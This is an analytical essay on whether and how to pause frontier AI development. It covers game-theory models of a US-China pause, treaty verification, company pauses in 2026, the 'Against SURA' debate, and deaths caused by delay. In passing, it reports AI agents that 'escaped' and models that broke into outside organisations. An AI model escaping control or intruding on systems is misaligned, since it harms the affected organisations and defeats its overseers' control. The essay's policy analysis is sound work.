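Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from losing control, *C*, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, so *C* is 1 and 4 in the tables above. By their formulas, a joint pause between two equal rivals is stable once *C* reaches about 1.6. Once *C* reaches about 8.9, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. A government that expected loss of control to kill its whole population would probably put *C* above 8.9.

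These thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if winning brings only 70% of the advantage assumed so far. Doubling the model's measure of the countries' uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

Countries have more trouble agreeing to a pause when one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both paused or both raced. It prefers to keep a joint pause once *C* reaches about 0.4, but the country behind prefers this only once *C* reaches about 2.8, because racing is its best chance to catch up. If the leader would win 88% of the time and *C* is 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, and the rival should race. A treaty therefore has to offer more to the country that is behind, which is now probably China.

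The low figure of 1.6 generously assumes that a pause removes the danger completely and that governments believe in the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If a pause only halved the risk, to 7.5%, the same calculation would put the threshold for a stable joint pause at about 3.8. A leader who put the risk at 2%, but expected the same gain in speed from racing, would keep to a joint pause only if *C* were at least about 18.

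The model also treats each country as a single person who chooses once. Real governments face elections and lobbying, and can change course when they see what others do. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries. They present self-interest as necessary for a feasible pause but leave open whether it is enough, since states also need a way to check on one another.

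As evidence that governments are becoming more afraid, they cite polls, expert statements and official action. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results with the government. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries signed a declaration warning of catastrophic risks. Several countries then set up AI safety institutes.

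This shows growing concern among experts and the public, but it is weak evidence of the value of *C* for the people who would sign a treaty. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In November 2026 he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI). Judging by these remarks, he is probably closer to the first table than to the second.

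### What nuclear treaties show

Supporters of a pause often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under inspection. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty is part of the reason, though American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less need for weapons of their own.

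The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, from building nuclear weapons, or North Korea, which signed, withdrew and then tested a bomb. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities, but they needed intelligence from governments to discover undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

The world has survived these failures, but it may not survive the failure of a ban on superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. If ten countries could each build such a system, and each had an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise not to, the chance that all ten would keep their promises is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

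Advanced AI chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways. Many countries have uranium deposits, but only a few companies can make these chips. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value, whereas enriched uranium stays dangerous for far longer than any treaty is likely to last.

In other ways, chips are harder to control than uranium. Inspectors can test a sample of uranium to see how enriched it is, but a chip keeps no comparable record of the programs it has run. The same chip can be used for a hospital's work and then to train a banned model. People can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a bomb. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, fixed by physics, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI has no known minimum and has been falling.

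The nuclear treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it. Under a pause, the countries leading in AI would themselves have to stop, so arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer comparison. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side agreed to retire more than 4,000 warheads and admitted inspectors to its bases, so hostile powers can accept limits and let each other check them. But both already had far more warheads than they needed, so neither had to give up a weapon that might have won their contest.

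### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September was due to hold its next round in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The same officials were also to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The hotline's details were still undecided when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

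Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for a US-China hotline to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share. He thought one likely case was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said he and Xi both wanted regulations. At the same summit, however, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry wants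 the United Nations to have a central role, which Trump is unlikely to accept.

In the week of the summit, the United States tightened its export rules and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. These controls give American officials practice in tracking chips, but they also push China to make its own. Bessent said this was why Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors can learn less by watching TSMC and ASML.

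Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. None of the steps so far limits what either country may build, but they resemble the start of the staged path that Scher and colleagues describe. That path begins with a joint declaration and other confidence-building measures and reaches a ban only much later.

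Countries could not yet rely on remote monitoring either, because today's chips have too many security weaknesses. Inspectors would have to work on site. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues expected secure monitoring devices inside chips to take another two to five years, plus time to make new chips or refit old ones. On that estimate, the devices were still one to four years away at the end of 2026. A treaty could start without them, but it would need many more inspectors and much more access to private and military data centres.

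### From feasibility to a judgement

The five-year example gave the verified treaty a single 80% chance of holding. That figure combined the chance that governments adopt a treaty with the chance that they keep it, and the two affect its value differently. Let *a* be the probability of adoption and *k* the probability that the parties keep the treaty once it is in force. If they keep it, the probability of catastrophe falls by *b* percentage points. If someone breaks it, the probability rises by *h*, perhaps because a careless country takes the lead. The expected reduction is

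*a* × (*k* × *b* − (1 − *k*) × *h*)

Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of being adopted and, if adopted, a 60% chance of being kept. Suppose also that it lowers everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points if kept and raises it by 5 if broken. The expected reduction in risk is 0.05 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5), or 0.2 percentage points. Among eight billion people, that is an expected 16 million lives saved, before subtracting any deaths the treaty itself would cause.

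The small chance of adoption reduces the treaty's expected benefit but cannot make it harmful, provided a failed campaign does no damage. A small chance of compliance, however, can make the treaty do more harm than good. With these numbers, the gain and the harm cancel out when *k* is one third. Below that point, it would be better if nobody signed, and raising the chance of adoption would increase the expected harm. The objection that China would never sign is therefore weaker than the objection that it would sign and cheat.

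Better inspections raise *k*. Raising it from 60% to 80% would increase the expected reduction from 0.2 to 0.35 points, even if governments were no more likely to sign. Better inspections would probably also make governments more likely to sign, since each could be surer that the other had stopped.

By this calculation, modest measures can reduce expected risk as much as ambitious ones. A working incident hotline with a 90% chance of adoption that removed only 0.3 points of risk would reduce expected risk by 0.27 points, more than the treaty at its original odds. Governments can also do both. If the hotline built enough trust to double the treaty's chance of adoption to 10%, the expected reduction would grow by another 0.2 points. If it instead persuaded leaders that they had done enough and the treaty's chance fell to zero, the net gain would be only 0.07 points.

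## Should one company or country stop if the others go on?

Until governments agree on a pause, each company and country has to decide for itself whether to keep building. The usual reason for carrying on is that if we stop, someone worse will build it. Philosophers call this a replaceability argument, because it depends on who would take the place of anyone who refused. It has four premises:

- Rivals will continue if we stop.
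- Those rivals are more dangerous than we are.
- Our staying in the race makes the outcome safer.
- A safer outcome is enough to justify taking part.

Anthropic moved towards this reasoning in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In March, protesters asked the leading companies to promise to stop if all the others did. Anthropic had expressed interest in the idea, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, its new policy did not explicitly commit to even that.

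### Will the rivals go on?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026. Several of the stops affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August 18 | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 |
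| Anthropic, August 31 | External tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, by September 25 | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 30 | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

The dates are when the companies announced or reported the stops. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause.

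There is no sign that any of these pauses led a rival to stop. Anthropic announced its August pause less than two weeks after OpenAI's, but its own models had also broken into outside organisations, which explains the timing at least as well as OpenAI's pause does. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same week OpenAI reported its wider stop. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

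OpenAI remained competitive after pausing, however. By November 19 it had new models, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. The companies also paused only briefly, mainly to fix their own security and safety problems. Their pauses are therefore weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a long public pause intended to get them to pause too.

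Paul Berg had already put off a risky experiment of his own when, in 1974, he and other leading scientists asked laboratories everywhere to suspend certain work on combining genes from different organisms. The laboratories largely complied, and the next year scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety practices. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, presents this as a solution for AI companies, none of which wants to slow down alone. But the biologists were mostly academics who depended on public grants, and they had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

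Rivals might also go on more slowly if the leader stops, because those that copy its methods or train on its models' outputs would have less to copy. By one measure, China was about six months behind the United States in late 2026. A commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, had a score that an American model first exceeded on April 23. Abu Baker concluded that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead. That seems right, though a month is a very short pause.

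### Are the rivals more dangerous?

Most developers can name a rival they consider less careful. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that people on both sides of most conflicts sincerely believe they are in the right. If every company speeds up because it considers itself the most careful, at most one of them is correct. Buterin therefore wants people to act in ways that would still work well if everyone did the same.

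His objection gives a company reason to distrust its high opinion of itself, but one company may really be more careful than another. How much it matters who builds a superintelligence depends on the danger. It matters a great deal if the danger is that an authoritarian government could use the system to dominate other countries. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a well-meaning company's system could kill everyone just as a reckless company's could.

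The record of the more cautious companies is not reassuring. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* notes that Amodei himself recognised that OpenAI was not the only company whose agents had escaped. Mowshowitz thinks that, at their present standard, the companies would very probably fail to carry out their alignment plan even if it could work.

### Does staying make the outcome safer?

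Amodei's case for continuing is what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy them. In an example quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, fits this account.

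Mowshowitz answers that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place, so it doesn't need to build the most capable model first. By competing for first place, Anthropic also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

A company may think its own effect on the race is too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim that he has harmed no one, yet the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover holds each bandit responsible for his share of the total harm, even if no victim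 could notice what he did. A company that makes each of its rivals hurry by only a few days is in a similar position if many companies do the same.

This pressure can cancel the benefit of staying in the race. Suppose a careful company has an even chance of reaching superintelligence before a careless rival. Its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the rival's would carry 30%. If the careful company stays, the average risk is 20%. If it leaves, the rival wins and the risk is 30%, so staying lowers the risk by ten percentage points.

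Now suppose that competition makes both companies rush, which adds five points to the risk of each system. The risk from staying is then 25%, only five points lower than the risk from leaving. If haste adds ten points, staying is no safer than leaving. Nobody has measured the effect of haste, so a person can believe that the rivals are careless and will never stop, and still think it safer to leave.

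### Is a safer outcome enough?

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams published the standard example for doubting that a person should do work they oppose because others will do it anyway. In it, George, a young chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find a job. An older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will go on whether or not George joins, and that if he refuses, the job will probably go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal.

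If only results matter, George should accept the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought George could rightly refuse. He argued that people are more responsible for what they do themselves than for what others do because they refused. Under a theory that counts only results, George would have to give up his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans made that useful. Williams's view depends on some moral difference between causing harm and allowing it, which most people accept but strict consequentialists reject.

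Glover had less sympathy for people who refuse to take part only to keep their own hands clean. He doubted that Alexander Solzhenitsyn's maxim, that the lie may come into the world but not through me, could justify letting a worse outcome happen. He also thought "someone else will do it" excuses much less than people suppose, because a refusal can influence others.

Glover's bandits share responsibility for a harm that no single bandit noticeably worsened, and George may have good reason to refuse even though his refusal makes the result worse. So even if a company shows that taking part lowers the total risk, it has not shown that taking part is permissible. Its position is also harder to defend than George's would be if he joined the laboratory, because he could hope to slow the work down, while the company would be building a system that might kill everyone. But results matter more when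 the possible catastrophe is that large, and George's refusal would be much harder to defend if it made human extinction more likely.

### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026 these questions divided people who all wanted an international pause. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a post called *Against SURA*. The letters stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, supporters of SURA hold three views about people who take alignment seriously:

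- Companies run by such people must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Such employees should quit, even if they work on alignment or think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries led by such people should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, takes a similar view of employees. “You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic”, she said in Shapira's interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

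Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably fail, and wants to have a Plan C ready. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the safety-minded companies widen their lead as much as they can, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. Alexander objects that SURA would remove the companies and staff this plan needs.

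Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may fail, and that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee left. But he disagrees with Alexander about the effect of one more leaving. He thinks people who resign and warn the public help bring about a global pause, while Alexander thinks SURA makes even that less likely. Mowshowitz expects moderate versions of SURA to help under Plan C too, though he is unsure. He also disputes Alexander's claim that SURA had become the consensus in their circles, and says few people hold the full version.

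They disagree more deeply about how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really well-executed version of Plan C would have a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was “extremely wild” to expect a company to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is undecided, but he can see several routes to a probability of catastrophe above 90%. The case for keeping careful companies in the lead is strong if the probability is 25%, but almost disappears if it is above 90%.

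They also disagree about whether taking part is wrong in itself. Mowshowitz thinks it seems wrong as a matter of duty to build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. He concedes that a person might still decide to do it after weighing the consequences, but says they should not pretend it is innocent.

Alexander defended himself with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. One is that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or good people to desert its army. Pace instead imagines drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and another group of citizens arming itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether the government should reward the second group or arrest it too. Alexander's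 analogy fits better if the careful company can make its system safe, but Pace's fits better if that system is itself likely to escape control, because the Ukrainian army does not threaten to destroy the people it defends.

### Stopping on trial

*Against SURA* leaves out a middle course. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) says that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause and admits this late in his post. Alexander had made a similar complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker repeatedly proposes a mutual pause and the other responds by denouncing a unilateral one.

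In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If no one else pauses in response, it resumes training.

This greatly weakens the replaceability argument, because the careful company does not leave the race for good. In the earlier example, with five points of extra risk from haste, the risk of catastrophe was 25% if the company stayed and 30% if it left. Suppose that stopping could also lead everyone to pause, which would cut the risk to 5%. Leaving for good then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of a general pause is above 20%. A trial pause might reduce the company's chance of winning only from 50% to 45%, which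 would bring the risk to 26% if nobody followed. It would lower the overall risk if the chance that others followed were above about 5%.

Irving doubts that a company's promise to stop if others do would be easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies seldom do. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep its earlier conditional pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse to stop.

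Such promises can also be unreliable because they come from one person rather than the company. Shapira, in *Special Report*, asks whether Hassabis was speaking for Google DeepMind when he backed a joint pause in January, since one of the company's policy leads later mocked a coordinated slowdown. The Tribune reports that Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive. It also warns that American antitrust law could obstruct an agreement among companies to slow down.

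A trial pause has a similar weakness, because rivals have to be able to see it. As Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic's own documents show that it delayed training in November. Outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work that stopped. Evaluators inside the company could confirm a stop. The company would also need to say in advance how long it would wait and what would count as rivals following suit, or they could just wait for it to start again.

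A trial pause also has to delay capabilities, and few of the recent measures delay them much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of its research continues, though Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next would achieve more if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

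### A country that stops first

Lifland applies the same idea to the United States. He wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a country that stopped alone could not gain enough time.

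An American pause would have to persuade China to pause too, which it could do only if Chinese leaders were racing because they distrusted America. Otherwise the pause would only shrink America's lead, leaving less time for a later pause, which Bostrom thinks is the most valuable kind. If America leads by about six months and China keeps up its pace, a one-month pause would use up about a sixth of that lead, and a one-year pause would leave America about six months behind.

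## How many people would die while waiting?

A pause makes patients wait for whatever cures advanced AI would have brought. Bostrom gives the usual starting figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* also estimates about 62 million deaths in 2024 and projects a slow rise as populations age.

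The World Health Organization estimated what percentage of deaths in 2019, the last year before the Covid pandemic, came from each cause. Applying those percentages to 62 million deaths gives these rough totals.

| Cause | Share | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other circulatory disease | 32% | 20 million |
| Cancer | 17% | 10.5 million |
| Other chronic disease, such as diabetes, dementia and lung disease | 25% | 15.5 million |
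| Infections, malnutrition, and conditions of pregnancy, birth and the newborn | 18% | 11 million |
| Accidents, suicide and violence | 8% | 5 million |

About half of those who die are 70 or older, and nearly five million are children under five.

### Why 62 million is an upper limit

A one-year delay would cause 62 million deaths that year only if advanced AI would otherwise have ended all death immediately. It would have had to prevent deaths from car crashes and wars as well as cancer, and reach everyone in the world on the day it arrived.

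Suppose instead that its cures eventually prevent half of all deaths but are phased in evenly over ten years, preventing 5% of deaths in the first year, 10% in the second and 50% from the tenth year on. If everything happens a year late, an extra 5% of deaths, or 3.1 million, occur in each of those ten years, and none after that. The total is 31 million, half of the 62 million who die each year. Slow progress after the discovery therefore spreads the extra deaths over a longer period without reducing their number, provided that the delay pushes back every later step by a year.

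Delaying AI may not delay every step in getting treatments to patients. If a country won't have enough nurses to give a new treatment until 2040, its patients lose nothing when the treatment arrives in 2033 instead of 2032. Ordinary medicine also keeps improving, and researchers might find some of the same cures before the delayed AI does.

### From a discovery to a saved life

To develop a new drug, scientists first find something in the body for it to act on, design a molecule and test it on cells and animals. AI can probably shorten this stage the most. Doctors then test the drug on people, first for safety and later to see whether it works. According to a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval, and only about 8% of those that entered trials succeeded. Better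 AI could raise the success rate by choosing better drugs, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether a patient's tumour comes back. Proving that a treatment for ageing works by counting survivors would take decades, so to approve it sooner, regulators would have to trust earlier signs, such as blood tests.

Regulators then have to approve the drug, companies have to make it in bulk, and health services have to pay for it and deliver it. The Covid vaccines show how much these last steps matter. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although it has been curable with drugs since the mid-twentieth century. Most of the patients who die of it would benefit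 more from better access to care than from a new drug.

Other uses of AI may also spread slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates that once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, there is a 25% chance it would actually be doing half of them within three years and a 50% chance within ten. His estimate covers office work, which doesn't require clinical trials.

### What Amodei promised, and what had arrived

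Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known argument that AI would bring cures quickly. He predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most genetic disease, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan. He accounted for clinical trials, which he argued are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and only a huge study can detect any benefit. He added that regulators move much faster when a treatment works very well, as they did with the Covid vaccines. He expected poor countries to lag behind.

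Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, says that two years later Americans are entitled to ask which diseases AI has cured, and it names none. The question is fair to ask about the industry's promises, but it doesn't test Amodei's forecast well, because his five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. He thought that might happen as early as 2026 or take much longer.

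AI's contributions to medicine had been useful but far smaller. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, saves biologists years of laboratory work. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib. In a 12-week trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose breathed slightly better, while those on a placebo got slightly worse. But the trial had only 71 patients, too few to show whether the drug saves lives.

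In 2026 the most capable AI systems made their most spectacular advances in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A computer can check such a proof as soon as it is written in a formal language, but a cancer drug has to be given to patients and followed over time. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how soon cures will reach people.

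### What a pause leaves running

Most proposals would stop companies from building more capable general systems but would leave existing ones in use. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that researchers and businesses could keep finding new uses for today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. Specialised systems could also improve, and Bostrom accepts that they might produce a medical breakthrough, even an effective treatment for ageing. He says people could then accept a much longer wait for superintelligence.

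How much medical AI work could continue during a pause depends on the rules. Under the 2025 draft treaty, anyone could train a system like AlphaFold without approval, since its training took only about 3 × 10²¹ operations. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴, which is above the treaty's upper limit, so training it would have required an exemption from the technical body. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would make computing power scarcer for everyone, including hospitals and drug companies. His ban on superintelligence defines the term so broadly that it might cover models doctors already use.

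A pause could even speed up some medical research. A Townhall column cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running models for users, and proposes raising that to at least 75%. If a pause stopped large training runs, companies could lend the idle chips to medical researchers. But the column overstates the case when it says curing cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029 is "very doable", since that is barely two years away and most cancer drugs spend far longer in trials.

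Waiting causes only the deaths that the delayed systems would have prevented and other medicine would not. If superintelligence would eventually prevent 40% of deaths, and existing models and specialised AI could prevent 10% without it, a one-year delay would cause 30% of that year's 62 million deaths, or about 19 million.

### The break-even

A pause that lowers the probability of human extinction saves lives in expectation, and its waiting deaths can be set against them. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number who die each year, and *s* the share of those deaths that the delayed AI would have prevented. A year's delay costs *s* × *D* lives. If it cuts the probability of extinction by *b*, it saves *b* × *N* lives in expectation. The two are equal when

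*b* = *s* × *D*/*N*

About 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 62 million, die each year. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay must cut the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation as it loses. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of them, the required cut is 0.075 points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Waiting deaths per year of delay | Break-even for one year | Break-even for five years |
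|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 points | 3.75 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.375 points | 1.875 points |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.075 points | 0.375 points |

The verified treaty in the five-year example cut the risk by ten points, enough to save more lives than it loses even in the top row. Gan's early one-year pause cut a 75% risk to 15%, which is 80 times the reduction needed. The share of deaths that AI would have prevented matters more when the risk is small. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, or half a point. The delay then loses more lives than it saves if AI would have prevented all deaths during that year, but saves lives overall if AI would have prevented half.

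A short pause needs to reduce extinction risk only slightly to offset the deaths it causes. Lifland's median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. At most, 340,000 to 510,000 people would die as a result, and the delay would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure.

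The calculation counts everyone now alive equally, leaves out people not yet born, and treats a death from disease during a pause like any other death. Each choice is open to dispute.

### Lives or years of life

A healthy child and an 80-year-old with heart disease each count as one life, but the child has many more years to lose. Counting years of life instead of lives usually lowers the break-even, because most people who die in a given year are old.

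Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years if nobody builds superintelligence. If 8.3 billion people went extinct, 332 billion years of life would be lost. Suppose AI would have prevented every death during a year's delay, and its cures would have given each of those people an average of ten more years. The delay would then lose 620 million years of life, and the break-even would fall from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.19. If AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the break-even would be about 0.019 points.

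This changes if AI could reverse ageing. The 80-year-old would become young again and could expect as many more years as the child, so the old patient would lose as many years by dying during the delay as anyone else would lose through extinction. The break-even then returns to 0.75 points. Counting years therefore favours a pause if AI brings ordinary cures, but makes little difference if it brings rejuvenation.

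### What earlier delays cost

Delay has caused deaths before. In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that South Africa's government caused more than 330,000 deaths by holding back HIV drugs between 2000 and 2005. They compared the number of people it treated with the number it could reasonably have treated, using neighbouring Botswana and Namibia as a guide. This was possible because the drugs already existed, doctors knew how well they worked, and similar countries had acted sooner. Nobody can make that comparison for AI, because its cures don't exist yet and there is no other world where it arrived earlier. A pause is also meant to make people safer, which South Africa's delay did not do.

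Slow drug approval is a closer comparison because it has benefits as well as harms. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained as many as 310,000 years of life from getting new drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. By that estimate faster review did far more good than harm, though the researchers converted economic gains into years of life rather than counting patients. Delay has also prevented harm. Around 1960 an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in countries that had approved it.

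These cases show that regulators can kill people by being slow and that the victims are hard to see. But they can't show how fast AI should arrive, because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, while nobody could correct an AI mistake that had killed everyone.

### Would the wait end?

All these figures assume that a one-year pause lasts a year. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (end of November 2026), the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy argues that such a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period in which money leaves the field. In wolajacy's view, AI advances because computer chips steadily deliver more computing power for the money (Moore's law) and because investors keep spending more. wolajacy argues that investors spend because they expect rapid progress, so a pause would break the momentum, make it hard to restart,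 and leave only Moore's law to drive AI forward. As evidence that investors are easily frightened, wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Some technologies have stalled in this way. Nobody landed on the Moon in the fifty years after 1972, although the United States knew how to do it. But the Moon landings made no money, while AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that a slowdown would hurt American companies and the stock market, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a collapse. The Huang crisis can also support the opposite conclusion. According to *AI #196*, the market fell so far that President Trump stepped in to reinstate Huang, which suggests that a government might also act to revive investment after a pause.

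Moore's law also counts against the argument. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $600 million in ten years, and far more companies and countries could afford it. A loss of investment might add a decade to the wait but would be unlikely to make the wait permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers the risk of a very long stop low because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. Her reply works better against lost investment than against a legal ban, which a government could keep in force even if people wanted the technology.

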